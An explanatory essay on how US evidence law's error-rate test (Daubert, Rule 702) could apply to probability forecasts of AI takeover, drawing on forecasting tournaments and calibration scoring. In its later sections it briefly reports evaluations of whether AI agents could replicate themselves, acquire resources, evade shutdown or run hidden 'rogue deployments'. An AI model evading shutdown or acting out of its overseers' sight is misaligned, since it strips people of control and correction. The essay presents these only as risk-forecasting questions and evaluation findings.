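# Known or potential error rate as a test for one-off forecasts about AI

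## What the error-rate factor asks of expert evidence

In US federal courts, a judge screens expert testimony before a jury hears it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge may consider, among other factors, the "known or potential rate of error" of the expert's method. This is the share of the method's answers that turn out wrong, counted over many cases where the truth is known. Judges have applied the idea to DNA tests, lie detectors and engineering opinions. It is much harder to apply to forecasts about artificial intelligence, especially forecasts of whether AI systems will gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, which is usually called AI takeover.

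Suppose a voice examiner testifies that the caller on a recording is the defendant. Researchers have tested the examiner's technique on tens of thousands of comparisons in which they knew who was speaking, so a lawyer can ask how often it picks the wrong person and get a percentage. Now suppose a professor of computer science testifies that the chance of AI takeover this century is 10%. No AI takeover has ever happened, and nobody can rerun the century many times to count how often one occurs. The professor has made a one-off forecast, meaning a forecast of an event with no close precedent and no repetition. A colleague who puts the chance at 0.1%, or who says it will not happen, is in the same position. Philosophers dispute whether a single event can have a probability at all. Either way, a court must decide what to do with the professor's number, and in 2026 a judge had to rule on testimony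 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### The test in Daubert and Rule 702

The plaintiffs in *Daubert* blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, an antinausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. At the time, some federal courts admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced that test. It made the trial judge a "gatekeeper" who must find expert testimony both relevant and reliable before admitting it, and it suggested several considerations: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential rate of error, whether standards control how people carry it out, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

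The Court said that this list was not a definitive checklist. By "reliability" it meant what scientists call validity, which is whether a method gets at the truth. Berger notes in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2011) that the Court chose the word deliberately. Commentators have criticized the choice because scientists distinguish the two terms, since a method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The Court sent the case back without applying the list to any of the plaintiffs' eight experts, so it never showed how to examine error rates in real evidence.

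Two later decisions clarified the judge's duty to screen expert evidence. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff's experts relied on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs, a class of industrial chemicals, to argue that PCBs had contributed to an adult electrician's lung cancer. The mice had developed a different cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great and only the expert's say-so connects them. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), where an expert had inspected a burst tire and concluded that a defect caused the blowout, the Court extended the judge's duty to "technical" and "other specialized" knowledge. A witness therefore cannot avoid the inquiry by saying that an opinion rests on experience rather than science, which matters here because many forecasters would say that.

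Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. It requires that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts or data, that it come from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule does not mention error rates, but *Daubert* treats them as one way to judge whether a method is reliable. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added that the party offering the expert must show the court that each requirement is more likely than not met. This standard was not new, but some judges had not been applying it. *Toward a More Apparent Approach to Considering the Admission of Expert Testimony* (Schroeder, 2020) collected decisions in which courts had left juries to decide whether an expert had an adequate basis or had applied a method properly.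 Schroeder, a federal judge, chaired the subcommittee that was considering the amendment.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the expert's work, not to the probability the expert gives, so a 10% forecast can meet it as well as a 90% forecast can. The party also doesn't have to show that the expert is right. Schroeder points out that the committee's notes allow experts who contradict each other to both pass, so a court could in principle admit both the professor who puts AI takeover at 10% and the colleague who puts it at 0.1%.

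### A rate that could be counted

When the Court named the error-rate factor in *Daubert*, it cited one example, *United States v. Smith*, a 1989 decision by a federal appeals court in Chicago. Tamara Jo Smith, who had been convicted in a fraud case, objected to the trial court's use of a voice-identification expert. The expert had used a spectrograph, a machine that charts the pitch and loudness of recorded speech over time. An examiner compares the chart of an unknown voice with that of a known one and decides whether they match.

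The appeals court looked at studies of how often such examiners make mistakes. The largest covered some 35,000 comparisons, and the court took from it a rate of 2.4% for false identifications and about 6% for false eliminations. A false identification, or false positive, occurs when the examiner declares a match between voices that belong to different people. A false elimination, or false negative, occurs when the examiner rules out the person who was speaking. In a criminal trial, a false positive may lead to the conviction of an innocent person, while a false negative may let a guilty person go free. A single overall error rate would not show which mistake the method tends to make.

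The researchers could calculate these percentages because they had many cases and knew the true answer in each, having made the recordings themselves. They also used roughly the same method throughout, so errors in one comparison were evidence about the next. A forecast of AI takeover meets none of these conditions. There are no past cases, the truth will come out only when the forecast no longer matters, and two experts who both arrive at 10% may have used quite different methods.

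Even the voice figure is less certain than it looks. In *United States v. Raymond*, an earlier federal case, the judge described the same research, which a Dr. Tosi ran over two years with nearly 35,000 trials. The judge reported that examiners had wrongly identified an unknown speaker as a known one about 6% of the time, two and a half times the rate in *Smith*. A gap this large can arise without any miscounting, because the rate depends on whether it includes answers the examiner marked as doubtful and whether it combines easy conditions with hard ones. The *Raymond* court thought the "open" trials came closest to police work, because in those the unknown speaker might not be among the suspects. An examiner who knows the right voice is among them has an easier job. An error rate therefore describes a method under particular conditions, and anyone who quotes it for a different setting is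 assuming transfer, meaning that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another.

The chance that a declared match is wrong depends on how many of the compared pairs are true matches, as well as on the examiner's error rates, so a false-positive rate of 2.4% does not mean that a declared match has a 2.4% chance of being wrong. Suppose the *Smith* figures are rates for each kind of pair, and half of 1,000 pairs come from the same speaker. The examiner correctly matches 470 of those 500 and wrongly matches 12 of the other 500, so about 2.5% of the declared matches are wrong. If the police instead compare a recording with 1,000 loosely chosen people, and only 10 of the pairs are true matches, the same examiner, with the same charts and error rate, finds about 9 of the 10 but wrongly matches about 24 of the other 990. Roughly 72% of the declared matches are then wrong.

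The difference comes from the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the case at hand. With voice evidence, a court can at least argue about how the police found their suspect. With AI takeover, people disagree about which reference class to use (for example, new technologies, the arrival of a more capable species, or wars and coups), and the base rate depends on the choice.

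### What the Court left open

*Daubert* covers the error-rate factor in a few words and a citation. *Judicial Control of the Rate of Error in Expert Witness Testimony* (2015), a post on Schachtman Law's blog, objects that the Court did not explain which errors count, how to quantify them, or how much error is too much. Lower courts have had to settle these questions case by case, and their answers differ.

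It is unclear whose error rate the factor refers to. The Court wrote of "a particular scientific technique", which suggests a rate for the technique, whoever uses it. But the 2.4% in *Smith* describes the examiners in a study, and the examiner who testifies could be much better or much worse. Some courts have looked at the individual instead. *Daubert's Error Rate*, a list of rulings on the same blog, includes a 2006 appeal, *United States v. Moreland*, about a forensic chemist who could not supply an error rate. The court upheld the chemist's testimony because reviews of the chemist's own work had found no errors. In *Kumho Tire*, the Supreme Court suggested that a judge might ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong results. Only one engineer may use such a method, so the method's error rate may also be the individual's.

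The law professors Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin distinguish framework evidence, which describes a general scientific proposition, from diagnostic evidence, which applies that proposition to an individual case. They argue that the analysis of error rates should often differ between the two. The distinction is useful for forecasts about AI. A witness might testify that experts tend to predict that new technologies will arrive sooner than they do, and a court could check that claim against old predictions. If the same witness then puts the probability of AI takeover at 2%, the court also needs a reason to trust the step from the general tendency to this number.

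The Court also left unclear whether only a measured number counts. On a narrow reading, the expert either has a numerical error rate or the judge notes that there is none. On a broad reading, the factor also covers a judgment about how likely a method is to go wrong, given its design and flaws. The word "potential" supports the broad reading if a known rate comes from testing and a potential rate is a judgment of this kind, made when nobody has measured the rate. But "potential" could equally mean a rate that someone could measure but has not yet measured.

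The rulings in *Daubert's Error Rate* differ in how they treat experts who cannot give an error rate. Trial judges have excluded an industrial hygienist, a civil engineer testifying about boat design and an expert in epidemiology testifying about a nasal spray, partly because none of them could provide one. But in *United States v. Chischilly*, a 1994 appeal over a DNA match, the court accepted an unquantified rate because the government had shown that false positives were rare enough to infer a low one. The same reasoning counted against an engineer in *Wright v. Case Corp.* (2006). The judge rejected the engineer's alternative designs for a safety bar, partly because their error rate was unquantifiable but potentially very high.

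Taken strictly, the restricted reading would leave even a respectable science such as epidemiology, on which courts rely constantly, with nothing to offer under this factor. The federal judiciary's 2011 reference manual, quoted in the 2015 post, states that for epidemiology "there is no way to determine a rate of error". Fingerprint examiners can practice on prints of known origin, but nobody has a set of chemicals whose true effects on people are known in advance, against which to score epidemiologists. The statistics that epidemiological studies report, such as p-values and confidence intervals, measure only random sampling error and leave out errors from a biased design or an overlooked cause.

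The post replies that epidemiologists can often estimate those other errors. Its example is a study of antidepressants in early pregnancy, drawn from five Nordic countries. Across the whole population, the odds of a particular heart defect were 1.48 times as high among children whose mothers had taken the drugs. When the researchers compared only siblings, who share a mother and much else, the ratio fell to 0.56. The 95% interval for the siblings runs from 0.21 to 1.49, which just includes the original estimate, so the post goes too far in treating this as a reversal. Still, the comparison exposes a weakness in the first result and gives some idea of its size, without a count of how often epidemiologists are wrong. At most, the broad reading offers roughly the same kind of check for a forecast about AI, which is to look for the weak points and test how much the answer changes if they fail.

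In *Kumho Tire* the Court restated the factor as whether a technique has a "high" known or potential rate of error, which suggests a ceiling above which the evidence is excluded. Some judges have excluded experts because their error rates were too high, but they have not agreed on a figure, and *Daubert's Error Rate* calls the tolerable level "a judicial mystery". It cites a trial court that excluded polygraph results after finding that the low error rate presented came from tightly controlled tests, and that the false positive rate in realistic situations was 10%. It also cites Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, who has written that a 13% error rate in reading polygraphs would probably be too high.

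Alternatively, the expert need only disclose the error rate, and the jury can then discount the testimony accordingly. Mark Haug and Emily Baird defended a version of this in a 2011 law review article. They would admit any expert who can account for the measurement, random and systematic error in the evidence, and exclude any who cannot. The 2015 post objects that scientists are not very good at finding their own errors, so a witness's honest account may be badly incomplete.

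Disclosure makes more sense than a ceiling for a forecast expressed as a probability. A forecaster who says 50% before each toss of a fair coin has made no mistake, however the coins land, so there are no wrong answers for a ceiling to limit. One can instead check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. A badly calibrated forecaster may still be useful to someone who knows about the fault. If the events that a forecaster puts at 20% have happened 10% of the time, over a long and relevant record, a listener can read 20% as 10%.

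### How judges use the factor in practice

*The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Seidman Diamond, 2014) provides the best evidence on which reading judges follow. Earlier research had suggested that judges found the error-rate factor hard to understand and used it less than the others. Meixner and Seidman Diamond suspected that those studies had looked for it too narrowly. In 208 federal district court cases, they counted the words each judge wrote about each *Daubert* factor and about other considerations. They counted explicit discussion of error rates separately from what they called implicit analysis, where a judge directly assesses the validity of the expert's method without mentioning a rate.

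When the implicit passages are counted, judges discussed potential error more often and at greater length than any other *Daubert* factor. The implicit analysis also predicted the judge's final ruling on whether to admit the evidence. Meixner and Seidman Diamond conclude that judges closely examine the methods themselves rather than relying only on outward signs of quality such as peer review.

The counts are good evidence of where judges put their effort but weaker evidence of what the error-rate factor means. A paragraph on a small sample or a missing control group is about error rates only if one already accepts the broad reading. Someone who prefers the restricted reading could file the same paragraph under testing, or under Rule 702's requirement of reliable methods. Meixner and Seidman Diamond present the broad reading as one possible interpretation of the Court's words. The link between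 long analysis and the final ruling also needs care, because the analysis may follow from the decision rather than lead to it. A judge who has decided to exclude an expert has to write more to explain what is wrong with the expert's work.

Even so, the findings bear on the professor's forecast. Judges seem often to have asked how a method could go wrong and how badly. One can ask that equally about a forecast of AI takeover and a forecast that AI will remain safely under control, though either, as a one-off forecast, would fail a test that only demanded a number.

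### What could stand in for a rate

Three kinds of evidence might partly substitute for a missing error rate, and they correspond fairly well to the points that *Daubert* left unsettled. If the rate that matters is the individual's, the natural substitute is the forecaster's calibration record on other questions that have since been answered. If it is the technique's, one can collect past predictions about technology and see how often people making that sort of prediction were right. Both methods produce real counts, but they help only if accuracy about elections or computer chips is evidence of accuracy about AI takeover, and it may not be.

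The remaining substitute is to estimate the forecast's error rate from the error rates of its parts. Most forecasts of AI takeover rest on component methods, techniques that each supply one part of the answer, such as extending a trend in computing power or multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Some of these methods have been used often enough elsewhere to have error rates of their own. Combining those rates into one for the whole forecast takes judgment about how the errors add up and what the forecaster has left out. The result would therefore be a potential rate in the broad sense, and a court that insisted on the restricted reading would have no reason to accept it.

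## Stating a forecast so that it can be wrong

Nobody can count a forecaster's errors without first deciding what an error would be. The forecast "AI may take over" can't be wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome. Many old predictions about technology have the same fault. The professor's forecast of a 10% chance of AI takeover this century is better, but people in 2101 could still disagree about whether it was wrong.

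### Writing the claim

A forecast first needs to define the event it predicts. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked people for the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

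That is precise, but it describes a different event from takeover. If AI systems ruled eight billion healthy people against their will, humanity would not be extinct and the economy might be booming, so the answer would be no. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, posted a summary online, where one reader commented that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If so, an expert who answers one question when the court is asking the other could be off by a factor of five without being wrong about AI.

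Takeover is also harder to define than extinction, because people might hand over control willingly. The same reader wondered about a world where humans defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. Few people would call that a takeover, so the definition has to include some sign that humans object.

Without a date, "AI will take over" can never turn out false and "AI will never take over" can never turn out true, because there is always more time. The forecaster should also give a probability instead of saying "may", and say what it assumes about human precautions. The chance that an asteroid will hit Earth depends on whether one counts attempts to deflect it. Similarly, a 10% chance of AI takeover if governments do nothing might be 3% if they act. Somebody also has to judge whether the forecast came true. One participant in the study thought the answer to a question about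 AI behavior depended so heavily on who was judging it that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

The professor's full claim might read: "Allowing for the precautions people are likely to take, there is a 10% chance that, starting before the end of 2100, AI systems will direct the armed forces and power grids of countries with more than half the world's people, and will still do so five years after those countries' governments first tried to stop them. A panel chosen equally by both sides will decide whether this has happened." Five years is too short to show that the loss of control is permanent, and the wording excludes a slow surrender that no government resists. But a lawyer can now ask the professor whether the 10% refers to this event or another one, and can ask the colleague who expects AI to stay under control how likely the same event is.

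If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, and no wording can fix that. A takeover might leave people alive but unable to convene a panel to score the forecast. Any score people record for an extinction forecast will therefore come from a world where extinction has not happened, and it will favor whoever gave the lower probability.

### How little one outcome shows

Suppose the panel finds that no takeover occurred. The professor has not made an error, since a 10% forecast of takeover gave that result a 90% chance. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. For other forecasts, the outcome is evidence about which one was better, and the strength of that evidence is easy to calculate.

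Suppose a second expert puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1%, and the professor puts it at 10%. If AI does not take over, the outcome favors the second expert by 0.99 to 0.90, the probabilities the two gave to no takeover, or 1.1 to one. A listener who had trusted them equally would then lean toward the second expert by about 52% to 48%. If AI does take over, the outcome favors the professor by 0.10 to 0.01, or ten to one, and the same listener would lean toward the professor by about 91% to 9%. The second expert would need about 24 non-events in a row, on separate questions where the two again said 1% and 10%, to gain as much as the professor would from one takeover.

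A bolder forecast of safety would not gain much more. Someone who had called takeover impossible would beat the professor by 1 to 0.90, or about 1.11 to one, but would beat the 1% forecaster by only 1.01 to one. Reaching 2101 safely would be almost no evidence of whether the risk had been 1% or zero.

### Whether a single event has a probability

On one view of probability, there was no correct number for either expert to find. Richard von Mises, a mathematician writing in the 1920s, defined probability as the frequency that an outcome approaches in a long series of similar cases. An insurer can give the probability of death within a year for a large group of 40-year-old men, but von Mises held that the phrase has no meaning when applied to one of them. By this standard, the professor's 10% isn't a probability, because it refers to a one-off event.

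Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working independently in the 1920s and 1930s, treated probability as a degree of belief that can be measured through bets. A person who is 10% sure of a takeover should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. On this view, single events can have probabilities, and we can detect one kind of error immediately. Someone who gives takeover 10% and no takeover 95% would pay $1.05 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one will pay $1, and would lose five cents whatever happened. Any two probabilities that add up to 100% pass this test, including the professor's 10% and 90% and a colleague's 0.1% and 99.9%. De Finetti denied that there was a true probability in the world that could show either of them to be wrong.

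Choosing the comparison cases is a problem on both views. A 40-year-old man may also be a smoker and a mountaineer, and the death rate differs for each group he belongs to. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have often treated it as a weakness of the frequency view. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every interpretation of probability that could guide anyone's beliefs or actions. Somebody still has to choose the class if degrees of belief ought to follow frequencies, and if any coherent belief is acceptable, a judge has no reason to adopt the professor's number. Hájek suggested treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The professor would then have to say "10%, given that AI resembles earlier technologies in these respects", and the court could ask about the resemblance.

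A forecaster might try to avoid the dispute by replying that an error rate describes a method, not a single event. In *United States v. Smith*, for example, the court applied a technique's 2.4% error rate to one voice on a phone call, even though nobody could repeat that call either.

The reply is right that a method can have an error rate even when the event in question is unique, since every trial concerns something that happened once. But it is hard to say what the professor's method is. It could be expert judgment, expert judgment about technology, or expert judgment about unprecedented events many decades away, and each description would have its own error rate. Voice examiners face the same question, as the gap between the figures in *Smith* and *Raymond* showed, but even a narrow description of their work covers thousands of tests. For takeover forecasts, the more closely a description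 fits the professor's work, the fewer scored cases it covers, and the closest description covers none. The reply thus moves the reference class problem from the event to the method. This helps somewhat, because people can score a method on other questions, but it remains doubtful whether its record on those questions would carry over to takeover.

### The case against using the number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic can reason from past cases, reason from a theory, or ask for trust in personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI extinction.

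Insurers use past cases to set a driver's premium, and their estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they compare. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on Greece's possible departure from the euro, which could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it.

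Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids to show how a good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate the energy of an impact to how often impacts of that size occur. They can extend this relationship to sizes that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these steps give a probability for an event without precedent in human history. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to estimate how much computing a human-level system would need, by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much shakier, and the calculations also do not address loss of control.

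That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster (someone picked for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record on ordinary questions shows whom to believe on one like this. They also calculate that scoring forecasts would almost never expose a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks.

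Narayanan and Kapoor weaken the argument about past cases by conceding that no event has a uniquely correct reference class and that AI differs from other events in degree. A poor reference class would then still support an estimate, though a poor one with a wide range. The asteroid comparison is harder to answer. Small impacts are evidence about large ones because the same physics governs both, but nobody has established a comparable relationship between the failures of present AI systems and a takeover.

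Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these forecasts in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept that better evidence could one day justify relying on these forecasts. They set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, since they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. A court could not do the same, because under Rule 702 a forecast of safety needs the same support as a forecast of disaster.

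### What defenders say

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for unrepeated events, partly because percentages are clearer than words. A team of engineers might call both a trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy "very unlikely" and mean wildly different probabilities. Giving a percentage doesn't imply having much evidence for it. Someone tossing a coin should give heads a 50% chance whether they know the coin is fair or know only that it is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone can ask what evidence supports the number, as a cross-examiner does in court, and if the expert has little, the number's clarity will not make up for it.

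Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. He argues that if they give a politician's impeachment a 17% chance, an oil trader will do better in the long run using 17% than a number picked at random, so it seems perverse to deny that 17% is the chance of impeachment. This is a good answer to von Mises but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, because Samotsvety earned that trust on questions that people could later score. Alexander's own 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100 has no such track record, and he accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly.

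He adds that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The second claim seems right, but the 50% comes from dividing the future into two possibilities. Someone equally ignorant who divided it into extinction, takeover without extinction, and neither would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

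Others value the way forecasts change with the news. On Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, rose to 45% by late January and reached 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Newspapers still disagreed in those weeks, and the changing forecast helped readers weigh their reports. The forecast could be judged useful because the invasion settled the question, but nothing similar will settle a forecast for 2100 in time to be useful.

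Writers who decline to give a number still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They are comparing two futures, neither of which has a reference class.

### Questions with earlier answers

A forecaster who cannot be scored until 2100 can still say which earlier events should change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute built its study around this idea. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants worked on AI safety or related research, and most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation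 that paid for the study. The institute expected each of them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%.

Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

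The participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasts. Each participant spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used those figures to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

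To measure how informative a question was, Rosenberg and colleagues compared each participant's estimate before and after an answer. If the estimate moves from p to q, the gain is q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). They averaged the gains from a yes and a no, weighting each by how likely the participant thought that answer was. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a certain AI capability a 35% chance of appearing by 2030, and would change her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did and 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, the question's expected gain is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have an expected gain of about 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of that.

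The table gives group medians for five of the questions, with the concerned group first and the skeptics second.

| Question, with an answer due by 2030 | Chance of yes | Catastrophe by 2100 if yes | Catastrophe by 2100 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
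| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, changed their minds, the concerned group would shift greatly and the median skeptic not at all. A court could learn from this whom each group listens to, but a change of mind would be new evidence about AI only if those people had a good reason for it.

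The question about replication and shutdown did most to bring the groups together. It asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic they call Blake, whose forecast is 0.20%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose forecast is 22.9%. A yes would raise Blake's forecast to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. A no would barely change Blake's forecast but lower Yael's to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Their combined estimate gives a yes a 22% chance, so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points, only about one point narrower than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%.

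Larger movements were hardly possible for the skeptics. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The same arithmetic can expose a mistake in a forecast today. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of takeover at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI cyberattack at 1%, and says that such an attack would raise the takeover estimate to one in a thousand. The cyberattack scenario alone then contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the forecaster's total estimate.

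The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included a halving of the population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The institute changed the event and the date at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The same skeptic can give both 0.12% and 30%, so a lawyer who quoted either figure without the wording of its question would badly mislead a jury.

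The replication question remains open until the end of 2030. An assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents used inside companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgment that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large deployment from a company actively looking for it. On that evidence, the models of early 2026 did not meet the condition about evading shutdown. A yes would favor the concerned group's 25% forecast over the skeptics' 1% by 25 to one, while a no would favor the skeptics by only about 1.3 to one.

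The mathematics question was whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. A yes would favor the skeptics by two to one, since they expected faster progress here than the concerned group did. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favor the skeptics' final estimate over the concerned group's by only 1.25 to one. The mathematics result would be the stronger of the two, but it would rest on forecasts made in ten minutes, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far success on questions for 2030 should raise anyone's trust in an estimate for 2100.

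## Checking the forecasters' calibration records

Nobody can score the professor's estimate of a 10% chance of AI takeover before 2101, but the professor has probably made other forecasts whose outcomes are already known. A court could ask how accurate those were, much as it might ask how accurate a forensic chemist's earlier analyses were.

### Scoring a record

Suppose the professor made ten forecasts about AI in 2024, giving five events an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2025 and five others a 20% chance. Four of the first five happened, as did one of the other five.

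| Forecast | Number of events | Happened | Squared gap for each that happened | Squared gap for each that did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

To check calibration, one compares each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened. Events the professor forecast at 80% happened four times in five, and those forecast at 20% happened one time in five, so the professor's calibration is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The professor's squared gaps add up to 1.60 over ten forecasts, which gives a score of 0.16. A perfect score is zero, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

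A colleague who said 50% for all ten events would also be perfectly calibrated, since half of them happened, but would score 0.25. Unlike the professor, the colleague couldn't tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, and the 50% forecasts honestly reflected that.

A low Brier score can also mislead, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unlikely events, one of which happens, is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.01. That is far better than the professor's 0.16, but the forecaster needed to know only the base rate. It is fairer to compare a forecaster's score with the scores of other people, or of a simple rule, on the same questions.

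Ten forecasts are also a very small sample. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, exactly four of them will happen only 41% of the time. Checking forecasts of 1% or less takes far more questions. Even a huge record can be well calibrated overall but biased in the part that matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some very important areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

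### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best record for forecasters of AI extinction comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people (89 experts and 80 superforecasters) 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group materially changed the other's views.

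Argument had not settled the matter, but accuracy on the shorter-term questions might settle it. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
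|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four outcomes alone favors the experts over the superforecasters by between two and four to one. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to one, but that would be the right figure only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so a group that misjudged this would tend to miss on all four. The fair combined figure is probably nearer to the ratio for a single outcome than to 65 to one.

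On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. People who work on a technology may simply expect more of it, and in 2022 that tendency happened to help the specialists forecast AI.

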